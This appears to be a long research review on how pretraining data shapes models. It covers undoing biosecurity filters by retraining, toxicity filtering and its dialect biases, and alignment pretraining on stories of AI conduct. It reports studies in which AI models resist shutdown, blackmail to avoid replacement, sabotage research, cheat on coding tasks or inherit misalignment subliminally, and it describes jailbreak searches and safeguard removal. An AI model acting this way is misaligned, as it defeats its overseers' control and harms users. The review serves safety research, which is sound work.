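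The recovered 3-billion-parameter model also responded to new training much like one that had never been filtered. After both trained on laboratory measurements of mutations, their rank correlations on other viral proteins differed by no more than 0.001. Recovery slightly worsened predictions for non-viral proteins, but this loss was tiny compared with the ability regained.

Training on permitted data restored some of the lost ability. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered model only on measurements from non-viral proteins, its rank correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.14 to 0.21, a gain equal to 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The same training also improved an unfiltered model, which stayed ahead by 0.09, so the training narrowed the gap but did not remove the filter's effect.

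### Why the two results differ

The amount of retraining explains part of the difference. O'Brien and colleagues stopped at 305 million tokens, while Maiwald and colleagues continued to 1.3 billion. The largest protein model needed between 0.8 and 1.3 billion tokens to recover its ability to predict amino acids. If Maiwald and colleagues had stopped at 305 million, they too would have reported a model that still lagged on that measure. The comparison is rough, because a protein token is a single amino acid and a text token is most of a word.

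Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' retraining runs would cost about 50 dollars, and treat that as roughly the price of undoing the filter. But the filtered language models hadn't caught up when the runs ended, so 50 dollars would buy only a partial recovery. Nobody has established how much more training the models would have needed.

A larger difference is how much of the missing material the researchers put back. Maiwald and colleagues returned every viral sequence that their main filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues used a blocklist that removed about 35 million web documents, many of them harmless, and then retrained the models on fewer than 25,000 papers. Those papers closely matched the test, but they couldn't replace all the background material that an unfiltered model had learned from.

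Outside the laboratory, some of the data needed to retrain a filtered model would also be easier to get than the rest. Most viral protein sequences are in public databases, already sorted by organism, while collecting good text about weapons takes expertise. O'Brien and colleagues took their specialist papers and test questions from a project that had cost more than 200,000 dollars, and they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands on data. They concede that nobody knows how good the data would need to be. Maiwald and colleagues' figure of 80 dollars excludes the cost of finding and preparing data.

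The two teams also measured different things. One tested its protein model on predicting hidden amino acids, the task it was retrained on, while the other tested its language model on answering questions about scientific papers, for which reading the papers is only indirect practice. This choice of measure can matter a lot. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered 1.03-billion-parameter language model needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model, about one three-thousandth of the number O'Brien and colleagues used. A model may achieve this largely by picking up the style and vocabulary of medical papers, well before it can answer medical questions.

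The effect of model size is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues tested only one size, more than twice that of the largest protein model. Recovery took more compute in larger protein models, and Maiwald and colleagues think this could become a serious obstacle in much larger ones. But each token takes about four times as much compute to process at 3 billion parameters as at 650 million. Maiwald and colleagues' figures imply that the 650-million-parameter model needed 0.9 to 1.05 billion tokens, which falls within the range for the 3-billion-parameter model, so the extra compute per token could account for the whole increase between them. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the number of tokens needed to undo plain document filtering fell slightly as models grew.

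Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and used a single design. Better attacks might need fewer resources. Neither experiment measured whether the retrained model could help anyone cause harm.

### Using the removed documents against relearning

Developers normally leave filtered documents unused. DETER (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) uses some of them as negative examples that make the subject harder to learn later.

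After every 50 ordinary updates on the filtered text, the researchers took a batch of the most medical of the documents they had removed and adjusted the parameters to increase the model's error on it. These documents have a negative weight w in the general training formula. The model kept learning everything else from the ordinary updates. The extra updates added about 2% to the computation.

Glarou and Jaggi then retrained each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model.

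| Parameters | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after DETER | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 | 3 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 | 4 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1,580,000 | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2,090,000 | 20 |

Performance on medical questions suffered most. At the largest size, DETER raised the error on these questions by 4.09 over the unfiltered model, compared with 1.27 for filtering alone. The error rose by 0.59 on biology questions and 0.16 on general questions, compared with 0.44 and 0.03 for filtering alone. The researchers used weaker negative updates at this size to protect general ability, so the comparison across the four sizes isn't perfectly controlled.

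Even after a 20-fold improvement, two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data, and the computing would cost a few cents at the prices Maiwald and colleagues assumed. Every model that Glarou and Jaggi tested recovered. They kept retraining their two largest models well past that point. The DETER models still did worse on medical questions than the ones with filtering alone, as intended, but by then token filtering was protecting about as well as DETER.

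Their failed variants show why a low score before retraining is poor evidence that the knowledge will stay missing. Training software uses running averages of past updates to guide the next ones, and Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for the ordinary and the negative updates. When both kinds shared one set instead, the model scored far worse on medicine at the end of pretraining, but nearly all of the extra deficit disappeared within the first few steps of retraining. This suggests that the additional medical knowledge had been suppressed rather than absent. Sharing also badly damaged the model's knowledge of biology.

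### Open release and models behind an interface

Filtering can hold back people who lack suitable data, and it lasts much longer than the post-training safeguards it was compared with. It offers little protection when the removed material is public and well organised, as viral sequences are. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's account of the protein study, reports that some developers have cited filtering as a reason why it is safe to publish a model's parameters, but the evidence supports a narrower claim than that.

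Lack of skill may also deter fewer people in future. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes data filtering for biological models as a safeguard that slows or deters attackers but does not stop them, and warns that language models can help people remove such safeguards. An attacker who once needed to know how to retrain a model could increasingly leave that work to a coding agent.

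A developer planning an open release therefore needs to test what the model can do after an attacker has modified it or given it more information. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025), OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at hacking and, with web browsing, at biology. The resulting models performed worse than o3, a model OpenAI then kept on its own servers and rated below its "High" level of biological risk. Such a test covers both retraining and supplied text, but its reliability depends on how well the developer's own team can carry out the attack.

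Controlling access to the most dangerous data could make filtering more durable. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for this. When they removed only some virus families from the training data, performance fell mainly on those families, so the models couldn't easily make up the loss from data on the others. Restrictions would work best for data that isn't yet public.

For a model behind an interface, retraining is a smaller threat because the company decides who may train it and on what. Suppressing knowledge without removing it is easier to justify in that case, and filtering is a second layer of protection if a user gets past the refusals and screening. O'Brien and colleagues add that if a company's own staff try hard to retrain the knowledge into a model and fail, that is strong evidence that the model lacks it, which ordinary test scores can't provide.

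Text supplied during use is the harder problem for companies that keep their models' parameters private, because users paste in documents and many models search the web. Filtering the training data prevents neither, so the company also has to control what the model reads and check what it writes. If someone steals the parameters, those controls no longer apply, and the stolen model has only the protection that an openly released one would have.

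## What a model loses when offensive or harmful examples are removed

A chatbot that helps moderate a forum has to recognise insults, even though its developers never want it to write them. Offensive text therefore differs from weapons research, which developers would prefer the model to know nothing about. Many developers filter out both. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, Beam's developers removed sexual content from its pretraining text and then added separate safety training.

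Some researchers argue that removing offensive or harmful examples can backfire. A model trained on few insults may learn only vaguely what an insult is. Later safety training may then teach it to avoid particular phrases but not to recognize the same abuse in other words. If the argument is right, filtered models should be worse at detecting offensive text, and safety training should work less well on them.

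### Early evidence on toxicity filters

The evidence on detection goes back to Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), who pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each on differently selected text for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They identified toxic text with the Perspective API, a classifier that estimates from 0 to 1 how likely a passage is to be profane, insulting or threatening. They then fine-tuned every model the same way on each test task, so differences in the results should come from pretraining.

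Stricter filters produced models that wrote less toxic text but were worse at detecting it. Most kinds of question answering suffered too, even on subjects unrelated to toxicity:

| Documents removed | Training data left | Change in question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
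| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7% |

Longpre and colleagues note that the filtered models may have scored lower because they had less text to learn from. Having less text can't be the whole explanation, because removing the most toxic 5% of the data lowered the scores, while removing the least toxic 8% raised them. The model trained without the least toxic text also detected toxicity best on every dataset.

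Toxic documents in these collections were at least two and a half times as long as the average document. Books contained an unusual amount of profanity and sexual content, but also some of the best-written text. Removing all the books from one collection cut a model's toxic output by about 6% and its ability to detect toxicity by about 1%. A toxicity filter may therefore lower a model's scores partly by removing good long-form writing.

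### Whose words the filters remove

Word lists can also remove more text from some dialects than others, because a word that is abusive in one community can be ordinary in another. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined the list of banned words used to filter C4, a widely used collection of web text. The researchers estimated each document's dialect from its vocabulary and found that the list had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

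Methods that make a finished model less toxic can cause similar damage. Xu, Pathak and colleagues found in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) that such methods made models worse at continuing text that was in African American English or mentioned minority groups. They attribute this to misleading patterns in the labelled examples. For instance, if abusive comments often name a group, a method can steer the model away from the group's name instead of the abuse.

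Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four pretraining filters on sentences from the web. Their comparison included only sentences that at least one of the four had flagged. Among these, a list of sexual terms of the kind used for C4 flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. It also flagged 61.4% of sentences about women and 47.3% of those about men. A list of slurs flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than those about others, because it contained no vocabulary specific to transgender people. These figures don't measure what share of all web text about each group the filters would remove.

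Two annotators also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. One filter flagged a description of how to examine a wart. Stranisci and colleagues chose many of the sentences because automated systems disagreed on them, so the filters may make fewer mistakes on ordinary web pages. Even so, a filter that removes harmless uses of a word probably makes it harder for a model to learn when that word is an insult.

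### Adding 4chan to the training data

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that has read more toxic text is easier to correct afterwards. They started from the theory that a model represents many concepts as directions in an internal space, and that some directions must overlap because the model has more concepts than dimensions. If the directions for "insult" and "disagreement" have an overlap of 0.8, pushing the model one unit away from insults also pushes it 0.8 units away from disagreement. With an overlap of 0.1, that side effect shrinks to 0.1 units.

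Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, for all j other than i

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length 1, so the value runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap).

In a toy experiment, researchers trained tiny models with only four internal dimensions on sequences containing 12 patterns. At least one pattern in such a model must have an entanglement, or overlap with another pattern, of at least √(8/44), about 0.43. The researchers made four of the patterns rarer than the rest, to varying degrees. These four overlapped more with other patterns the rarer they were, and their entanglement fell towards the average for the rest, about 0.8, as they became more common. The researchers inferred that in a model trained on filtered text, toxicity may share its direction with more common, unrelated concepts.

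They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on real text from C4 and 4chan, the message board whose users had provoked Tay. They kept the C4 text at about 20 billion tokens and added enough 4chan posts to make up between 0% and 25% of the total. They trained two models on each mixture.

The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to measure how clearly the models represented toxicity. Each probe used the activity of one small component of the model to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. Probes on the model trained with 25% 4chan text were about one percentage point more accurate on average than probes on the model trained without any. More of its components also reached high accuracy, and the researchers later used the most accurate components to correct the model. Models with more 4chan text were also better at saying whether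 a statement was toxic when asked directly. General knowledge hardly changed. Among models trained on the same number of tokens, scores on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% with 20%.

Before any correction, the models trained on 4chan text produced more toxic output. The researchers then tried several remedies, focusing on steering, which shifts the activity of 30 components away from the toxic direction while the model writes. The table compares the model trained without 4chan text to the one trained on data that was 10% 4chan text. ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts are sets of prompts that tend to draw out toxic replies, and the Perspective API scored the toxicity of the replies from 0 to 100. The last two columns give each model's error in predicting ordinary web text.

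| Correction | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Error, no 4chan | Error, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
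| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Every correction left the 4chan model less toxic than the other model. The difference was slight after supervised fine-tuning and much larger after preference tuning, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

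Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's general ability. Its error of 3.23 means it typically gave the right next token a probability of about 4%, compared with 7% before steering. It is fairer to compare models with similar errors, such as the 4chan model under medium steering (2.85) and the other model under strong steering (2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The benefit is therefore less general than it appears from the rows of the table.

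The researchers also attacked the models with an automated search for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack worked on 82% of requests to the 4chan model and 80% to the other model. With strong steering, those rates fell to 38.5% and 46%.

Toxicity after steering began to rise again when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data, though it stayed below that of the model trained without any. Li and colleagues chose 10% after seeing these results and advise developers to find the right share for their own models by experiment.

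Training on toxic text improved detection without any steering, but it makes the models' output less toxic only with steering. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch steering off, which leaves a model more toxic than one trained on clean text.

### Keeping bad text but labelling it

Developers can also keep offensive text and label it as offensive. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues wanted to avoid the drawbacks of filtering, citing *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) for evidence that it severely reduces a model's abilities and can amplify social biases.

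One method uses a classifier to score every sentence in the training data and puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learns from both kinds of sentence and learns which marker goes with which kind. When people later use the model, the system starts its output with the "good" marker, so the model continues with the sort of text that followed that marker in training.

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity of the models' output was 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with markers. The model trained with markers also did slightly better on a reading task. The same classifier supplied both the labels and the final toxicity scores, so the improvement might be smaller by another measure.

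Filtering also reduced unwanted text considerably. But when the researchers used it to remove personal information or badly formatted code, it was the method that moved the model's predictions furthest from those of a much stronger model. They treated this distance as a sign of lost ability.

Marking text from the start of training worked better than adding the markers later. In the experiment on personal information, the score for unwanted text was 0.0013 with markers throughout training and 0.0018 with markers only in the second half. The markers didn't make the models safe against a determined attacker. When another model searched for prompts that would draw out bad text, the results kept getting worse over ten rounds, with no sign of levelling off.

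Labels may also work less well on some kinds of prompt. Li and colleagues tried two similar methods of writing a toxicity label into the training text. Both roughly halved toxicity on ToxiGen but barely changed it on RealToxicityPrompts.

### Rewriting harmful text

*Safety Pretraining* went further by changing the harmful text itself. Maini and colleagues rated web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and used a model to rewrite harmful passages so that they explained their context and risks. One page offered a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota, with little explanation. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynchings were and why they happened. The rewrite keeps the historical fact in the training data and adds a moral judgement.

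The researchers turned the worst pages, rated 4 or 5, into conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and the other speaker politely refuses and explains why. They then rewrote these conversations as educational articles about ethics.

The researchers added the ingredients one at a time to the training data of models with 1.7 billion parameters to see what each contributed. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

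| Pretraining data | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Text rated 0, plus rewritten text originally rated 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus harm tags and safety-aware generation | about 8% |

The researchers gave each model the same safety training, then fine-tuned it on harmless school mathematics before taking all these measurements. Before the fine-tuning, every model they compared had refused nearly all the harmful requests. The figures therefore measure how well safety training survives later changes to the model.

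Training only on safe text made the models easier to attack, which is consistent with the argument for keeping bad examples. Only this step in the table tests removal alone, and its effect was 5 percentage points. The later steps also taught the model how to respond to harmful material, so they don't show that exposure alone was enough.

Maini and colleagues report that moral education lowered the success rate by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for refusals and 10.2 for adding rewritten text to the safe text. These figures don't support their claim that moral education brought the largest gain, though adding the types of data in another order might give different results.

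When the researchers added the harm tags only during fine-tuning, about 30% of attacks succeeded, nearly four times as many as when the tags were in the pretraining data. The extra safety did not make the models noticeably less helpful in a test of 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects, although the paper's introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness from unnecessary refusals.

The follow-up study by Sam and colleagues connects these results to the 4chan work. Probes separated safe from harmful web text more accurately in models whose training introduced the rewritten text and refusals earlier, especially if the data also included harm tags. A model may therefore be able to learn a clear concept of harm from careful descriptions, without training on large amounts of raw abuse. Models trained only on safe text were also easier to break with automatically generated attack strings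 than models that switched to the rewritten text and refusals partway through training, at least when both used safety-aware generation.

### Offensive style and technical knowledge

These results seem to conflict with the success of filtering out knowledge related to biological weapons. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that whether filtering works depends on what the developer is trying to prevent. A tendency, such as writing insults or trying to help with any request, needs no precise knowledge. A model that has learned ordinary English can compose an insult it has never read. But a laboratory technique depends on particular facts that appear in few documents, so a model that never reads them has little to work from.

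They call this explanation speculative but found some support for it in the models from *Safety Pretraining*. The filtered models did not consistently withstand harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones, and prompts containing a few examples of the unwanted behaviour could draw it out. Filtering out biological knowledge had given their own models much more durable protection against retraining.

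The two lines of research also measure different things. Maini and colleagues counted how often a model went along with a harmful request, while O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers to technical questions. Filtering could therefore make a model more willing to help with something dangerous but less able to do so. For example, a model that knows no virology might try to answer every dangerous question about it and get them all wrong, so it would look unsafe on the first measure and safe on the second.

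The distinction between tendencies and knowledge doesn't settle every case. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that one model with token filtering was easier to teach to refuse medical questions, so ignorance sometimes helps with refusal too. But knowledge of hazardous biology seemed to help other models tell dangerous questions from harmless ones on the same subject. In some experiments, even text about AI systems misbehaving seemed to help alignment. Many harms also combine a tendency with knowledge. A convincing fraud, for example, needs a manipulative tone, which a model can pick up almost anywhere, and may need details of how a particular bank checks its payments.

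The evidence so far favours removing precise dangerous facts where they can be separated from useful ones, and keeping much of the merely offensive material in labelled or rewritten form. Keeping raw abuse is harder to justify. Training on it made models better at detecting toxicity, but they needed correction before they wrote less toxic text than models trained without it, and the experiments used small models. A developer who keeps raw abuse should test the model with and without the correction, since some users may be able to remove the correction.

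## How the choice of training text affects a model's conduct

Novels, film plots and research papers often describe AI systems that deceive people, seize power or resist shutdown. A model trained on these descriptions may learn that AI systems behave this way, so developers might want to filter them even when they contain no dangerous facts or abuse.

### How stories about AI might come true

A base model continues a text in whatever way its training data makes likely. If the text begins "You are an AI assistant" and then describes a plan to shut the assistant down, the model predicts what an AI would do next. Much of the training data relevant to that prediction is fiction and warnings about AI. Post-training then builds an assistant from a model that already makes such predictions.

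Researchers worry that training an AI system on writing about misaligned systems, which pursue aims their developers don't want, could help make it misaligned. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who studies the idea, said it was still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

Testing the idea takes models that differ only in what their training data says about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared four such models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each went through 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining:

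- The unfiltered model trained on ordinary web text. Its pretraining run came from O'Brien and colleagues' work on biological weapons.
- The filtered model trained on the same kind of text after a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data and 8% of the midtraining data.
- A third model trained on unfiltered text plus invented documents in which an AI misbehaves. These made up about 1% of its tokens.
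- A fourth trained on unfiltered text plus the same proportion of documents in which an AI behaves well.

The blocklist removed any document that mentioned an AI company, a fictional villain such as HAL 9000, or a technical term such as "large language model". It also removed documents that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". The researchers wanted high recall and accepted low precision. For example, they lost a news report about a public discussion of the ethics of military AI.

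Other language models wrote the added documents as news articles, lectures, research papers and science fiction. Each describes an AI in a difficult situation, what it chose to do and why it rejected the alternative.

The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts about AI safety. In each, the model picks one of two actions, and the misaligned action always offers the AI some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own goals. The results are averages over eight versions of each prompt, with the options in both orders.

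The added documents described situations similar to those in 2,671 of the scenarios, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario. The other 1,503 scenarios came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Matched scenarios | Unmatched scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
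| Misbehaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The results support the hypothesis, some more strongly than others. Removing discussion of AI made the model choose better on both sets of scenarios. Adding documents that show misbehaviour made it choose slightly worse, but only in situations like those in the documents. Adding documents that show good behaviour had by far the largest effect, which extended to scenarios unlike those in the documents.

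### Removing bad examples or adding good ones

On the matched scenarios, filtering cut the rate of misaligned choices by 14 percentage points, and adding good examples cut it by 36. Doing both brought the rate down to 4%, compared with 9% for good examples alone. After post-training, the extra benefit from filtering largely disappeared.

Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model's training text included almost nothing about how an AI should act when the stakes are high. The added documents often show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, so they describe both the bad option and the good one. Li and colleagues' work with 4chan text similarly suggests that a model benefits from learning what it should avoid.

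The comparison gives added text an advantage, however, because the researchers wrote the documents with the test in mind. Even the unmatched scenarios concern the same dangers, such as deception and power-seeking. The researchers also tried two collections of fiction less closely tied to the test. One consisted of out-of-copyright novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion. The other had nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous character whose name was a special token. Both were much less effective than the targeted documents.

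Tice and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Many of the tokens in stories describe plot and scenery, and a model this small may be unable to apply a lesson from an everyday adventure to a high-stakes decision. In either case, the large benefit came from documents about situations that the developers had already thought of. Filtering doesn't require developers to foresee such situations, but they do need a list of what to remove.

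### What remained after post-training

The researchers gave every model the same post-training, based on Olmo 3's. It consisted of about two million example conversations, some of them about safety, followed by preference tuning. They also trained versions with the added documents included only late in training. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the matched scenarios. For the last column, the models had a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

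| Training text | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 35 | 34 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 31 | 28 |
| Misbehaviour added throughout | 51 | 27 | 21 |
| Misbehaviour added at midtraining only | 67 | 45 | 42 |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| Good behaviour added at midtraining only | 6 | 24 | 14 |
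| Good behaviour added in a short stage after midtraining | 1 | 15 | 9 |

Post-training narrowed the differences but didn't remove them. Unexpectedly, the model trained on documents showing misbehaviour throughout its training behaved better after post-training than the unfiltered model. Early exposure may have made misconduct easier for post-training to target. Models trained on such documents only at midtraining still behaved worse than the unfiltered model, so this result doesn't justify adding such text freely.

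Tice and colleagues conclude that adding documents about good behaviour at midtraining captures most of the benefit. That is true of the base models, where the midtraining version did slightly better than the one with additions throughout, using about a tenth as many added tokens. After post-training, the midtraining version kept about half of the benefit without the standing instruction and about four fifths with it. The short extra stage, which used a billion tokens split evenly between documents about good behaviour and ordinary midtraining text, kept about nine tenths without the instruction.

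Adding training text late is attractive because a developer can try it on an existing base model. Training one of these models from scratch cost about $35,000, and a commercial model costs far more.

The additions somewhat reduced the models' ability. Across seven general tests, the unfiltered model averaged 49%, the filtered one 48%, and the models with good behaviour added 45% to 47%. With additions throughout, the score on a test of physical common sense fell from 66% to 55%, but the score for following instructions stayed at 62%. The researchers trained each model only once, so chance may account for part of these differences.

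The gains in conduct lasted through a further 728 million tokens of training on harmless programming and multiple-choice tasks. They didn't protect the models against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. The models were tested on choosing between two written options, which is very different from carrying out a task with real tools. These small models couldn't use tools well enough to test that.

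### OpenAI's test on a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good behaviour (about 340 million tokens) and a second copy on the same number of documents about misbehaviour. They omitted this stage for a third copy.

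All three copies then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden or exaggerated the effect of the documents. The three models ended up about equally capable.

On the two-option scenarios, the good-behaviour model did best and the misbehaviour model did worst, as expected. Compared with the original experiment, all three models chose the aligned action far more often, and the gaps between them were smaller. The gaps were even smaller on the scenarios without matching documents.

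The researchers then used seven tests of conduct in conversation. One had the model continue real ChatGPT conversations, selected because they tended to draw out deception. Another checked whether the model would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. On five of the seven tests, it made little difference whether the added documents described good or bad behaviour. The good-behaviour model did better on the blackmail test, and the bad-behaviour model did better on a test of concern for human well-being.

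Both models trained with added documents did at least as well on every conversation test as the model trained without them. If a model's conduct depended on the example set by the fictional AI, documents about misbehaviour should have made it worse. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made AI misconduct more prominent as a subject, which may have helped the models learn good conduct during reinforcement learning.

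In the last group of tests, the models worked on tasks as agents. Some tasks gave them a chance to break rules secretly, and others were programming problems they could pass only by cheating. Results varied from test to test, but the three averages did not differ significantly.

### What could explain the gap

The two experiments differed in several ways at once:

| | Four-model experiment | Test at o4-mini's size |
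|---|---|---|
| Added text | Up to 5.5 billion tokens, mixed with ordinary text | 340 million tokens, with nothing mixed in |
| Post-training | Example answers and preference tuning, partly about safety | Example answers and reinforcement learning, with nothing about safety |
| Way of answering | The model picks an option | The model reasons first |
| What the tests covered | Two-option scenarios | The same scenarios, conversations and agent tasks |

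The two teams' results differ partly because they ran different tests. Where they used the same scenarios, they found effects in the same direction. OpenAI's negative results come mostly from conversations and agent tasks that the other team didn't test.

The amount of added text probably isn't the main reason the gaps on the shared scenarios were smaller. The short late stage in the four-model experiment had a large effect with only 500 million tokens of documents, not much more than OpenAI used. The type of post-training is a more likely cause, and later work gives some support for that.

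Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. A clerk can follow a charter that requires work to be shared fairly, or pick the cheapest crew. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 example decisions in which the fair choice was also the cheapest, so the examples fit both rules.

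When the two rules later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation it described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so questions about its values would not have revealed the change.

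Reinforcement learning weakened the effect too. In a smaller model, the charter documents produced an uplift of 34% when the researchers followed them with example decisions, but only 8% when they used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. This fits OpenAI's result. However, an invented shipping office is a simple setting, and the researchers ran most conditions only once.

Anthropic had more success with agent tasks. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on stories about AIs that behave admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have. In a simulated office where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a related experiment, the improvement lasted through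 reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The documents also differed in that Anthropic's explained the AI's values and the stories narrated its reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues found that including reasons mattered in chat examples too. Training on examples of an AI declining to misbehave, in scenarios much like the test, lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the AI's ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

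This may also explain why fiction helped here but did little in the four-model experiment, where the virtuous AI was often a minor character. Anthropic's models were also more capable, and no one has tested both sets of stories on the same model.

Kutasov and colleagues also report some evidence for the original hypothesis. In a scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. They think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what pretraining taught it about AIs in general.

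Documents about good conduct therefore seem to give a model a starting tendency that later training can strengthen or overwrite. *Announcing Geodesic Research*, from the group behind the four-model experiment, reports that leading companies now use such techniques, but calls them "not a one-size-fits-all solution" once a model goes through commercial post-training.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

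Text can also change a model's conduct without mentioning conduct at all. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from data that seems to have nothing to do with them. Their main experiment worked like this:

1. Instruct a model, called the teacher, to love owls.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
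4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, called the student, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about owls.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that when GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. A student whose teacher had no favourite named the same animal or tree 12% of the time. Computer code carried the preference as well as numbers did. When the teacher was misaligned, its student gave harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations from the training data.

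The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student started as the same model. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* lists later studies in which teachers passed on more worrying traits, including a loss of safety refusals and, in agents, a tendency to delete files.

### Why the starting model matters

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, reproduced the effect in two small open models and looked inside them. They measured how an instruction such as "You love cats" changes the teacher's internal activity, and how fine-tuning on the numbers changes the student's:

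teacher's shift = average activity with the instruction − average activity with a neutral one

student's shift = average activity after fine-tuning − average activity before

The teacher's shift and the student's shift are each a direction in the model's internal space. The similarity between these directions, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, rose steadily as the student trained, but stayed at about 0.1 for students trained on a neutral teacher's numbers. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the student's acquired preference. Blocking the teacher's shift while the teacher wrote the numbers prevented almost all of the transfer.

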